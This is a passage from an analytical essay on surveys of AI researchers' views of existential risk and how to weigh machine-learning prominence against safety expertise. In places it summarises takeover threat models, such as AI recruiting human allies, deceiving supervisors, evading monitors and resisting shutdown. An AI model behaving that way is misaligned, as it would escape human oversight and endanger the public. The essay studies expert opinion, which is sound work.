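| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 24% | 90% |

The most-cited authors thought a catastrophe a third as likely as people at the AGI conferences did. Being highly cited does not seem to explain this, because the Greek researchers, who needed only to have published in the field, gave a slightly lower figure, 6 percent compared with 8 percent. That difference is too small to mean anything, with 29 replies in one group and 26 in the other.

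The AGI group is also a poor stand-in for safety specialists. Most of its members did technical work and wanted the field to return to the goal of building general AI, and only seven of the 111 had come solely for the accompanying conference on impacts and risks. They expected much more capable machines than the most-cited authors did, which could explain part of the gap. If only machines far beyond human ability could cause a catastrophe, each group's implied risk from such machines would be roughly:

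8 / 50 = 16% for the most-cited authors

24 / 90 ≈ 27% for the AGI group

These figures mix means with medians, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the two groups disagreed about what AI would be able to do as well as how dangerous it would be.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those groups knew who was asking. Bostrom was also writing a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

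More recently, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who answered their 2023 survey and 589 who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited. The team also checked whether characteristics such as citations, career length and employer were linked to forecasts of when AI would surpass humans at every task, or of how that would turn out, and reported that most had "minimal influence". Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of timing.

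However, they published no breakdown of the extinction answers by citations. A few hundred people are enough to detect a large difference, but a moderate one could easily be missed, and the field's leaders have far more than 1,000 citations. So the survey gives some reason to doubt that prominence makes much difference among ordinary authors, but it provides very little evidence about the top 100.

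### Time spent thinking about the danger

Respondents to the 2023 survey also reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the extinction questions, the median was 9 percent for those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5 percent for those who had thought about it "a little" or less. This is a weak measure of expertise, because the survey defined "a lot" as having thought enough to have one's own views, which a person can do without having read any safety papers.

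Another result in the same paper suggests a much bigger difference, but it is probably a mistake. It gives the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent as 71 percent among the 1,113 people who had thought more and 34 percent among the 621 who had thought less. Together those would make:

0.71 × 1,113 + 0.34 × 621 ≈ 1,001 people

According to the paper, 38 percent of the 2,704 people who answered that question, or about 1,028, gave a probability of at least 10 percent. That leaves only about 27 such answers among the remaining 970 people, or under 3 percent, although most of them had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount. The paper also gives a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome in both groups, which is impossible if 71 percent of one group answered above 10 percent. The difference between 9 and 5 percent is therefore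 safer to use.

Grace and colleagues warn that, as in the climate surveys, the difference could reflect either learning or self-selection, because people think more about things that already worry them.

Critics suspected that worried respondents had inflated the overall figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the poll to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, funded the survey. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replied that the invitation had mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best argument is that people who had hardly thought about the issue also gave a median of 5 percent. They are unlikely to have taken part because of strong feelings about AI risk.

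Grace's reply refutes the idea that a few campaigners produced the 5 percent figure. It also shows that the sample included some safety researchers, since she accepts that they were probably more likely to respond, though there were few of them. The participants who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Grace also ran the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon".

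### Familiarity with safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure safety knowledge more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded, about 10 percent. He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

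Many respondents knew little about safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) All respondents knew something about machine learning algorithms, though the safety researchers knew the harder machine learning concepts slightly less well than their colleagues did.

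Safety researchers were also much more worried. Their average agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All three groups leaned towards agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77 percent of the whole sample agreed.

The safety group probably had only seven members, though, since every average that Field reports for it is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example). Most of the safety researchers he invited came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded his study. A group this small, recruited mostly from one programme, cannot represent the field, although it would be surprising if people who had chosen to work on AI catastrophes thought the risk was overstated.

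Field also looked for a link between knowledge and worry across the sample. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, with a correlation of −0.23. That accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers:

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

The correlation is so small that the seven safety researchers could account for much of it, because they knew the terms and rejected the statement. The differences on some other questions were larger. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it.

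Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it, but his experiment gives that idea little support. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three of the readings warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned no existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news article. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a body of research and only about 20 people finished each text. The study shows that familiarity and worry are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

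Field also did not record citations. The academics in his study had a median of about five years' experience, so his results describe working researchers and graduate students more than leading researchers.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs a panel of AI experts who answer new questions every few weeks. It recruited prominent computer scientists, selecting them more by position than by citations. When it introduced the panel in 2025, 41 of the 76 computer scientists were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. The panel also includes economists, policy specialists and people from industry. The institute asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

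The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a forecasting round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The main question was whether AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI develops slowly and remains an assistant to human workers, and a 10 percent chance if it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

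Those forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI advances, so two experts could agree on how dangerous a given system is and still report very different overall risks. The highlights give one median for all the experts, with no separate figure for computer scientists or for people who work on safety. In earlier rounds, which covered the pace and uses of AI, forecasts differed little between the professions on the panel.

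Safety specialists gave higher figures in a separate survey. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees before the event. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
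| Machine learning authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people in five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Same | 10% |
| Attendees of an existential-risk summit, surveyed beforehand, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The gap between 5 and 25 percent is the best available estimate of how far safety specialists and machine learning authors differ, but it is a poor one. The summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI advanced greatly in between. The organisers had invited people because they worked on such risks, so the group, like the signers of a climate petition, was not a neutral sample.

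In an earlier project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the same institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap is not evidence about the two professions in general. But the project shows that people with a good forecasting record can study the specialists' case closely and remain unpersuaded.

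In the 2026 round, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public.

### Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Christiano

The most famous researchers disagree sharply, which averages hide. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, and all three are among the most-cited scientists in the field.

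Hinton told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). Bengio and Hinton co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* calling for action on extreme AI risks. LeCun has dismissed the danger, and in a 2023 post he put the probability of catastrophe below 1 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at 0 percent and Hinton at about 50, but those numbers come from the website of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI.

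No one could have predicted from citation counts alone which of the three would disagree with the other two. A two-to-one split among three friends and former collaborators is also weak evidence of what the thousands of other researchers in the field think.

Paul Christiano, by contrast, is known mainly for his work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He founded the Alignment Research Center, led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and that no one, including the US president, could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

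Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for the shorter period. In an interview described by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures together imply that it would have about a 30 percent chance of taking over in that time:

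10 / 33 ≈ 0.30

This is approximate, because he gave the figures on different occasions and attached a condition to one of them. It still helps to locate a disagreement, since a critic could accept his 30 percent but reject his forecast just because they think superintelligence is ten years away.

Part of his argument is more about politics than computing. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people, leaving the public unsure whether to blame AI, a company or the government. Publishing many machine learning papers does little to help someone judge that claim, and publishing many alignment papers may not help much more.

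Some people who study these problems do not share his alarm, so specialists evidently disagree about the risk, as famous researchers do. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who have both worked on alignment, put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1 percent. They argued that developers can inspect and adjust a neural network in ways that are impossible with a human mind. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI's effects on society, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to keep control of it.

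### The missing comparison

None of these studies recorded machine learning citations, safety publications and views on AI risk for the same people. Müller and Bostrom selected one group by citations but recorded nothing about its knowledge of safety. Grace and colleagues looked up citations for some of their respondents, but their only measure of safety knowledge was how much thought respondents said they had given the subject. Field tested familiarity with safety ideas but did not include citations.

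The omission matters because a difference in one kind of record can look like an effect of the other. Suppose that researchers with safety publications put the risk at 20 percent and everyone else puts it at 5 percent, however often other people cite them. Suppose also that 5 percent of highly cited researchers have worked on safety, compared with 20 percent of less-cited ones. The average estimates would be:

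0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75% for the highly cited

0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 5 = 8% for the less cited

Highly cited researchers would look less worried even though citations did not affect anyone's opinion. Comparing researchers with similar records of publishing on safety would show this. AI Impacts could make this comparison by searching for safety papers in addition to collecting citation counts, which it already does.

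The search would need clear rules about what counts as a safety paper, and the study would need to let a researcher belong to both groups. Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He worked on it as alignment research, but companies now use it to build commercial chatbots, so the same papers count towards his prominence in machine learning. Bengio worked on neural networks for decades and has since led an international scientific report on AI safety.

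Even a well-designed survey would not show whether studying safety makes researchers more worried. To find that out, someone would have to follow people from before they chose their specialty, as with climate scientists.

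## How could an AI version weigh machine learning prominence against safety expertise?

An AI version of the 2010 study could report the views of prominent machine learning researchers and safety specialists separately. Combining them into one figure is harder, because someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of record, and that decision can change the majority from sceptical to convinced. Anderegg and colleagues did not have this problem, because their convinced group was ahead in both publications and citations.

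An AI version could otherwise follow the original design by choosing a proposition, sorting researchers by whether they accept it, and counting their publications and citations, though each step was easier in climate science.

### Choosing a proposition

Anderegg and colleagues took their proposition from the IPCC, which had already specified a cause, a period and a probability. No comparable finding exists for AI, and the best-known public statements about it mostly recommend action.

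In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so whether a researcher signed it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who put the risk at 1 percent might sign because even that chance is intolerable, while another who put it at 20 percent might refuse because she distrusted the organisers.

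The October 2025 superintelligence statement is even less suitable. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, used it to demand a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Unlike the climate petitions, which mixed science with policy, it is entirely about policy. People could support the ban because they fear mass unemployment, even if they think extinction absurd, or oppose it despite thinking extinction likely, because they fear a less careful country would take the lead.

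The researchers would do better to write their own proposition, such as "There is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, by 2100." The 10 percent threshold is arbitrary and would put people who answered 9 and 11 percent on opposite sides. The researchers could avoid this by asking everyone the same question, having them answer with a probability, and reporting how many give answers above 1, 10 and 50 percent.

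### Who would count as convinced?

Signatures are the obvious substitute for a survey. The Center for AI Safety labels signatories of its 2023 statement by type, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio under "AI Scientists". This would make it easy to leave out the philosophers, economists and physicists whom its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions. It would be harder to correct for how the organisers found signatories. They wanted to show that experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously, which gave them a reason to approach famous people first. If they did, the signatories would have high citation totals even if fame were unrelated to opinion.

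The 2025 statement has the same problem on a larger scale. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Hinton among the initial signatories, along with the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actor Stephen Fry. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including the two most-cited scientists of all time. Looking them all up would take far longer than looking up 1,700 signers of one climate statement, which Prall could not find time to do.

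A July 2026 statement has a more relevant set of signers. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. He adds that a much larger share of the biggest names signed, and that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. A study comparing these signers' citations with their colleagues' would partly measure whom the organisers had approached.

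The closest equivalent to the IPCC volume is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led and which names its advisers and contributors. In the 2010 study, contributing to the IPCC volume was reasonable evidence of accepting its main finding. Contributing to the AI report is not comparable evidence, because the report reviews evidence on many risks and gives no headline probability of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report concludes that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, so a sceptic could contribute in good conscience. Researchers could check how many contributors also signed the 2023 statement, much as Anderegg and colleagues checked their IPCC authors, but those who had signed nothing would remain unclassified.

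### Is there a list of the unconvinced?

The closest AI equivalent is an open letter that BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, organised in July 2023. It begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity", which is at least a claim about the risk. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* describes the letter as an effort to counter "AI doom". Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,370 signers, most of them based in Britain.

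The BCS signers include people who plainly know AI, such as Austin Tate, an emeritus professor of knowledge-based systems at Edinburgh. But they also include the head of a think tank and a member of an institute for medical physics and engineering, because BCS drew its supporters from health, industry and professional bodies as well as universities. Comparing this list with the "AI Scientists" of the 2023 statement would set eminent researchers against a broad professional petition, which was the worst fault of the climate comparisons.

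Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued the sceptical case under their own names, but a few well-known critics are too few to form the unconvinced group. People who signed nothing cannot be counted as unconvinced either. About 96 percent of the employees in Mowshowitz's figures had not signed the July 2026 statement, and they presumably include some who never saw it, some who feared for their jobs and some who agreed with it but disliked the wording.

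The convinced and unconvinced groups would have to come from a survey. The researchers could take every author at the main machine learning conferences over several years, add people who publish safety research elsewhere, ask them all the same question and look up their publication and citation records. This would take more work than copying names from petitions, and many people would not reply. But the same method would find both sceptical and worried researchers, including those who have not stated their views publicly.

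### Counting safety research

Anderegg and colleagues identified climate publications by adding the word "climate" to a search. No single word works as well for AI safety. Many relevant papers never mention "safety", and "alignment" also returns papers on matching words between languages.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) acknowledges in *Still a drop in the bucket* that AI safety has no authoritative definition, and it deliberately uses a very broad one. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a narrow definition, covering work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and uses a language model to sort conference papers by title and abstract. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a language model check of the matches. *Real-World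 Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) combines safety with reliability and includes research on bias.

| Study | Where it looked | Safety papers | Share of papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixing safety and ethics | 3% |
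| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |

These totals differ partly because the researchers searched different places and partly because they defined specialists differently. Strauss and colleagues would count a person who has spent ten years on biased hiring software as a safety expert, while Silva and Oduro, who call their definitions "our main design decision", would count that person as an ethics researcher.

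The narrow definition is better for a proposition about extinction, since knowing about hiring software does little to help anyone judge that risk. Silva and Oduro would object to the proposition itself. They argue that the field's narrow idea of catastrophe leaves out the harm that racism does to Black people, and found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers they examined mention race. This is a serious objection to treating extinction as the only AI risk worth a survey, but it doesn't make researchers who study discrimination better judges of extinction.

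Even the narrow definition covers a lot of work that has little to do with estimating the danger. Silva and Oduro report that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics and that only 11 percent mention direct harms to society. Someone could write 30 papers on the inner workings of language models without considering how likely a catastrophe is.

Much of the relevant work is also missing from the databases. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and that researchers often release new results as preprints or blog posts. To include such work, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 papers. That was sensible for mapping the field's topics, but in a comparison of experts it would create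 a selection effect, because the choice of laboratories would influence who counted as a specialist. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because they are not peer-reviewed, and so missed some of the work by which specialists know one another.

Companies cause a different kind of gap. OpenAlex, the open database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected these from the company's website. They also discovered that their data lacked an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. Their total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research was 17,709, so that one omission lowered it substantially:

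13,000 / 17,709 ≈ 0.73

Including the paper would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports in which companies describe safety tests of new models, so an employee who runs these tests all year might have no publications. Some research is also never published. Strauss and colleagues found that published work declined between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

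A minimum number of publications worked tolerably in climate science but would be awkward here. Roytburg and Miller classed 9,634 authors as purely safety researchers, and only 1,233 of them had more than one paper in the study's collection. A minimum of two papers would remove 87 percent, and a minimum of 20 would leave hardly anyone. Those removed would include students who had helped with one project and experienced people who publish mainly on forums. Researchers could run the comparison with and without preprints, forum posts and company reports to see whether the result changes.

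Citation totals have the opposite problem, because a few are enormous. In October 2025 Bengio became the first living scientist with a million citations on Google Scholar, according to Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025). A single paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, accounts for 105,000 of them. Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity has 11,000, according to Semafor's *AI 'Godfather' hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025). It is implausible that the image paper is ten times as important, and even less plausible that it made Bengio ten times as good a judge of extinction risk.

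### One hundred invented researchers

Suppose 100 researchers answer the survey. Ninety are general machine learning researchers, each with 20,000 citations and one safety paper, and 27 of them (30 percent) are convinced. The other ten are safety specialists, each with 4,000 citations and 30 safety papers, and nine of them (90 percent) are convinced.

With equal weights, 36 of the 100 are convinced. Weighting people by their citations gives:

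(27 × 20,000 + 9 × 4,000) / (90 × 20,000 + 10 × 4,000) = 576,000 / 1,840,000 ≈ 31%

Weighting them by safety papers gives:

(27 × 1 + 9 × 30) / (90 × 1 + 10 × 30) = 297 / 390 ≈ 76%

Nobody has changed their mind between these calculations. The only difference is how many general researchers one specialist is worth. If that number is *w*, the convinced share is:

(27 + 9*w*) / (90 + 10*w*)

| Weighting | One specialist counts as | Convinced share |
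|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.2 general researchers | 31% |
| Equal | 1 | 36% |
| Square root of safety papers | 5.5 | 53% |
| Safety papers | 30 | 76% |

The share passes 50 percent when *w* passes 4.5. Anyone who reports that "most expert opinion, properly weighted" is convinced would therefore be claiming that each specialist deserves more than 4.5 times the weight of a general researcher, which readers can dispute if the report states it explicitly.

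The square-root row gives 30 safety papers about five and a half times the weight of one, because an author probably learns less from a thirtieth paper than from a second. This weighting produces a bare majority. Requiring at least five safety papers would be even cruder, since it would limit the sample to the ten specialists and produce a result of 90 percent.

Counting errors matter just as much. A broader definition of safety that credited each general researcher with five papers, on topics such as making image classifiers reliable, would cut the 76 percent to 54. If the databases missed two-thirds of the specialists' work because it was on forums and in company reports, the figure would be 62 percent. And under citation weights, adding one convinced researcher with a million citations would change the result from 31 to 55 percent:

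(576,000 + 1,000,000) / (1,840,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 55%

If everyone counted equally, that person would move the total only from 36 to 37 percent. Citation weights are the hardest to defend, because they let one person outvote 49 others and reward work that may be unrelated to the proposition. The invented specialists' low citation counts are also only an assumption. In ETO's broad collection, safety articles averaged 28 citations and AI articles averaged 16.

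### What does each group know?

General researchers can say that they build AI systems. They know how training works, how often promising methods fail and how far a laboratory result is from a working product. A safety specialist who misunderstands any of this could imagine dangers that no real system would pose.

Safety specialists can reply that the proposition is about what much more capable systems would do, and that someone can spend a career improving image recognition without considering that question. Eminence in a neighbouring subject is no substitute for expertise in the relevant one. Freeman Dyson, for example, was highly cited in physics, but that did not make him an expert on climate.

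*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) offers some help in deciding between these claims. Collins and Evans, both sociologists, asked who should contribute to technical decisions when politicians cannot wait for scientists to agree. Their answer depends on the "core-set", the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy, often only a dozen people. In their view, scientists outside the core-set have no more authority on the question than other citizens.

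Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most machine learning researchers from the count, but Collins and Evans distinguish kinds of expertise that would allow a less strict version. People with *contributory expertise* know enough to do research in a field, while people with *interactional expertise* know enough to discuss it intelligently with those who do. People with *referred expertise* have done research in a related field. Their example is the manager of a large physics project who has never built the detectors but knows from earlier work what building such things involves. Many prominent machine learning researchers have at least referred expertise in safety, since both fields study the same systems, and their work is much closer to safety than particle physics is to climate science.

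Collins and Evans also discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there, and government scientists made worse decisions by ignoring them. The scientists needed only enough interactional expertise to understand what the farmers were telling them. This is an equally good argument for counting safety researchers without doctorates or journal papers and for listening to engineers who run AI systems every day but have published nothing on risk.

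Collins and Evans say that before asking who is an expert in a field, one must decide whether the field is relevant at all, which is a harder problem that the categories don't solve. An experienced astrologer has a skill that few others could imitate, but it does not help with technical decisions. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to decide this, beyond asking whether the skills are continuous with accepted science. The sharpest critics of AI safety dispute that field's relevance. They accept that specialists know the literature on AI takeover, but doubt that the literature contains knowledge.

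The answer probably differs between parts of the field. A safety researcher who tests whether a model deceives its supervisors is doing ordinary experimental science, but nobody can run an experiment to estimate the chance that a future system will overthrow governments. American Scientist (2008), reviewing a later book by Collins and Evans, describes their prototype of contributory expertise as the ability to perform experiments in a specialised science. By that standard, specialists have contributory expertise on how models behave, but perhaps nobody has it on the risk of extinction.

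Collins and Evans say that "distance lends enchantment." Core scientists hear every objection and are slow to become certain, while scientists just outside the core learn a simplified version and become certain sooner. A survey could test whether this holds in AI. If it does, general researchers should give probabilities near zero or 100 percent more often than specialists, and specialists should give wider ranges. The survey would have to ask about confidence separately from worry, because a specialist can be both very worried and very unsure.

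### Worried recruits and company shares

The strong agreement among the invented specialists may have existed before any of them wrote a safety paper. Suppose eight of the ten were already convinced when they entered the field and one more became convinced later. The 90 percent would then include only one person who changed their mind. The other eight stayed convinced after studying the question, which is some evidence for their view, but people seldom abandon a belief they have built a career on.

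AI safety is more open to this suspicion than climate science was. Silva and Oduro cite earlier research that describes the field as a community with a shared commitment to preventing catastrophe and overlapping funders. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations in the network they studied stayed within either the safety or the ethics camp. Specialists who learn from the same people and write papers together may hold fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

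But general machine learning researchers also choose their field. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to work on making it more capable, so the people who do that work may be less worried than those who stayed away. Excluding safety specialists as biased would leave a sample with the opposite bias.

The field's rapid growth offers a way to distinguish learning from self-selection. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety research rose from 0.5 percent of accepted conference papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, traces the growth back to 2016. Many of the newcomers probably came for a job, a grant or an interesting technical problem. If repeated surveys showed that they gradually adopted the veterans' opinions, that would favour learning, though it could also be conformity.

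Prominent machine learning researchers and safety specialists can both have financial incentives that could bias their judgment. Many prominent researchers work for AI companies and may own shares in them, which strict regulation could make less valuable. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to investigate or publicise problems with their own products. A safety specialist at a nonprofit has the opposite incentive, because donors might lose interest if the danger turned out to be small.

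The two interests also don't correspond neatly to the two groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues examined. Many of the most-cited specialists therefore work for the companies building the systems they worry about. When such people ask for development to slow down, as some did in July 2026, they seem to be arguing against their financial interest, which makes them more credible. A cynic would answer that warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and that rules can protect established companies from new rivals.

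Collins and Evans suggest that outsiders ask whether a claim is so self-serving "as to give concern". A survey could record each person's employer, main funder and whether they own shares. If academics and company employees with similar publications gave similar answers, money would be a less likely explanation for their views. If their answers differed, that could still be because worried people choose different employers. Anthropic's staff were five times as likely as Google's to sign in July, which may reflect who applies to work there as much as what happens to them afterwards.

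### Alternatives to one weighted figure

The simplest alternative is to report the groups separately. In the invented example the researchers would publish 30 percent for general researchers and 90 percent for specialists, with the number of people in each. A reader who trusts one group more can apply her own weights. People such as Bengio, who are prominent in both fields, should have a category of their own, which would make four groups:

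| | Few safety papers | Many safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Few citations** | Ordinary researchers | Specialists known mainly within safety |
| **Many citations** | Prominent general researchers | Prominent in both |

Comparing the cells in a row would show whether safety research goes with greater worry among people of similar prominence. Comparing the cells in a column would show whether prominence goes with greater worry among people with similar amounts of safety research. The table still depends on how the researchers define a safety paper, and it doesn't give a single number. An average would give one, but it would hide a contestable judgment about how to weigh prominence against safety expertise.

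Weighting people by the accuracy of their past forecasts would reduce the reliance on reputation. Axios quotes a complaint that people who give odds of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling", and a record of checkable predictions would show whose judgment deserves attention. In one respect this method suits AI better than climate change, because new AI systems appear every few months and questions about them resolve quickly. The same article lists abilities that AI would need before humans could lose control, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Forecasters could make predictions about each ability, such as whether a new model will evade a particular monitor in a specified test by next June.

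Accuracy on such questions would have to differ a great deal to change the overall picture. If the tests gave each specialist twice the weight of a general researcher, the convinced share in the example would rise only from 36 to 41 percent. In practice, some general researchers would outscore some specialists and so receive more weight. Performance weights worked well in the nuclear safety panels, but predicting next June's results is a very different task from predicting whether humanity survives the century.

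A government could also examine the arguments instead of counting experts. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review by Jascha Bareis and his team of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. This finding is more useful to a policymaker than the papers' citation counts, because it identifies where the reasoning is weak and lets its defenders respond. But the team searched two databases of journal articles, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's account of the field implies that this search would have missed some of its main arguments. Weak papers also do not show that the conclusion is false, and a fair review would examine the case for reassurance just as closely.

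Examining arguments still requires experts, but different experts can judge different steps. Machine learning researchers are well placed to estimate how quickly systems will improve. Safety specialists know more about whether training can produce hidden aims and whether supervisors would notice them. People who know armies and central banks should judge whether those institutions could stop a hostile system, and neither citations nor safety papers measure that knowledge. A panel could publish its estimate for each step with the main objections and replies, as review editors require of IPCC authors.

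The panel would be slow, and its members would bring their prejudices. It is still the best use of the two kinds of expertise, because each group would answer questions about what it has studied. The survey with separate groups is cheaper and would be worth running too, because it would show the panel where the two groups disagree.

### Would names cause the same harm?

A survey avoids most of the trouble that followed the climate studies because it doesn't need to publish anyone's name, but a signature list does. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a plain-text copy of the July 2026 list, with job titles and a count of signers by employer, on the day of its announcement or soon after. The signers had chosen to appear, and the copy shows no sign of hostility. But it took one person very little time to make, so a critic could as easily add citation totals or photographs,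 as Prall did.

Of the 1,134 signers on that copy, 267, or almost a quarter, were anonymous. Their reasons are unknown, but most of the signers worked for four companies, and a researcher who offends one of those has few comparable employers left. Being listed could also hurt sceptics, particularly young ones who depend on safety funders for grants. In climate science, the people who feared a list were mostly on the much smaller side of the argument, whereas in AI both sides are large and powerful enough to harm people who disagree with them.

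The researchers could reduce the danger by classifying people only by their own answers. Inferring opinions from social media posts or conference appearances would lead to mistakes like that of the 2019 climate study, which listed Scott Denning as a contrarian.

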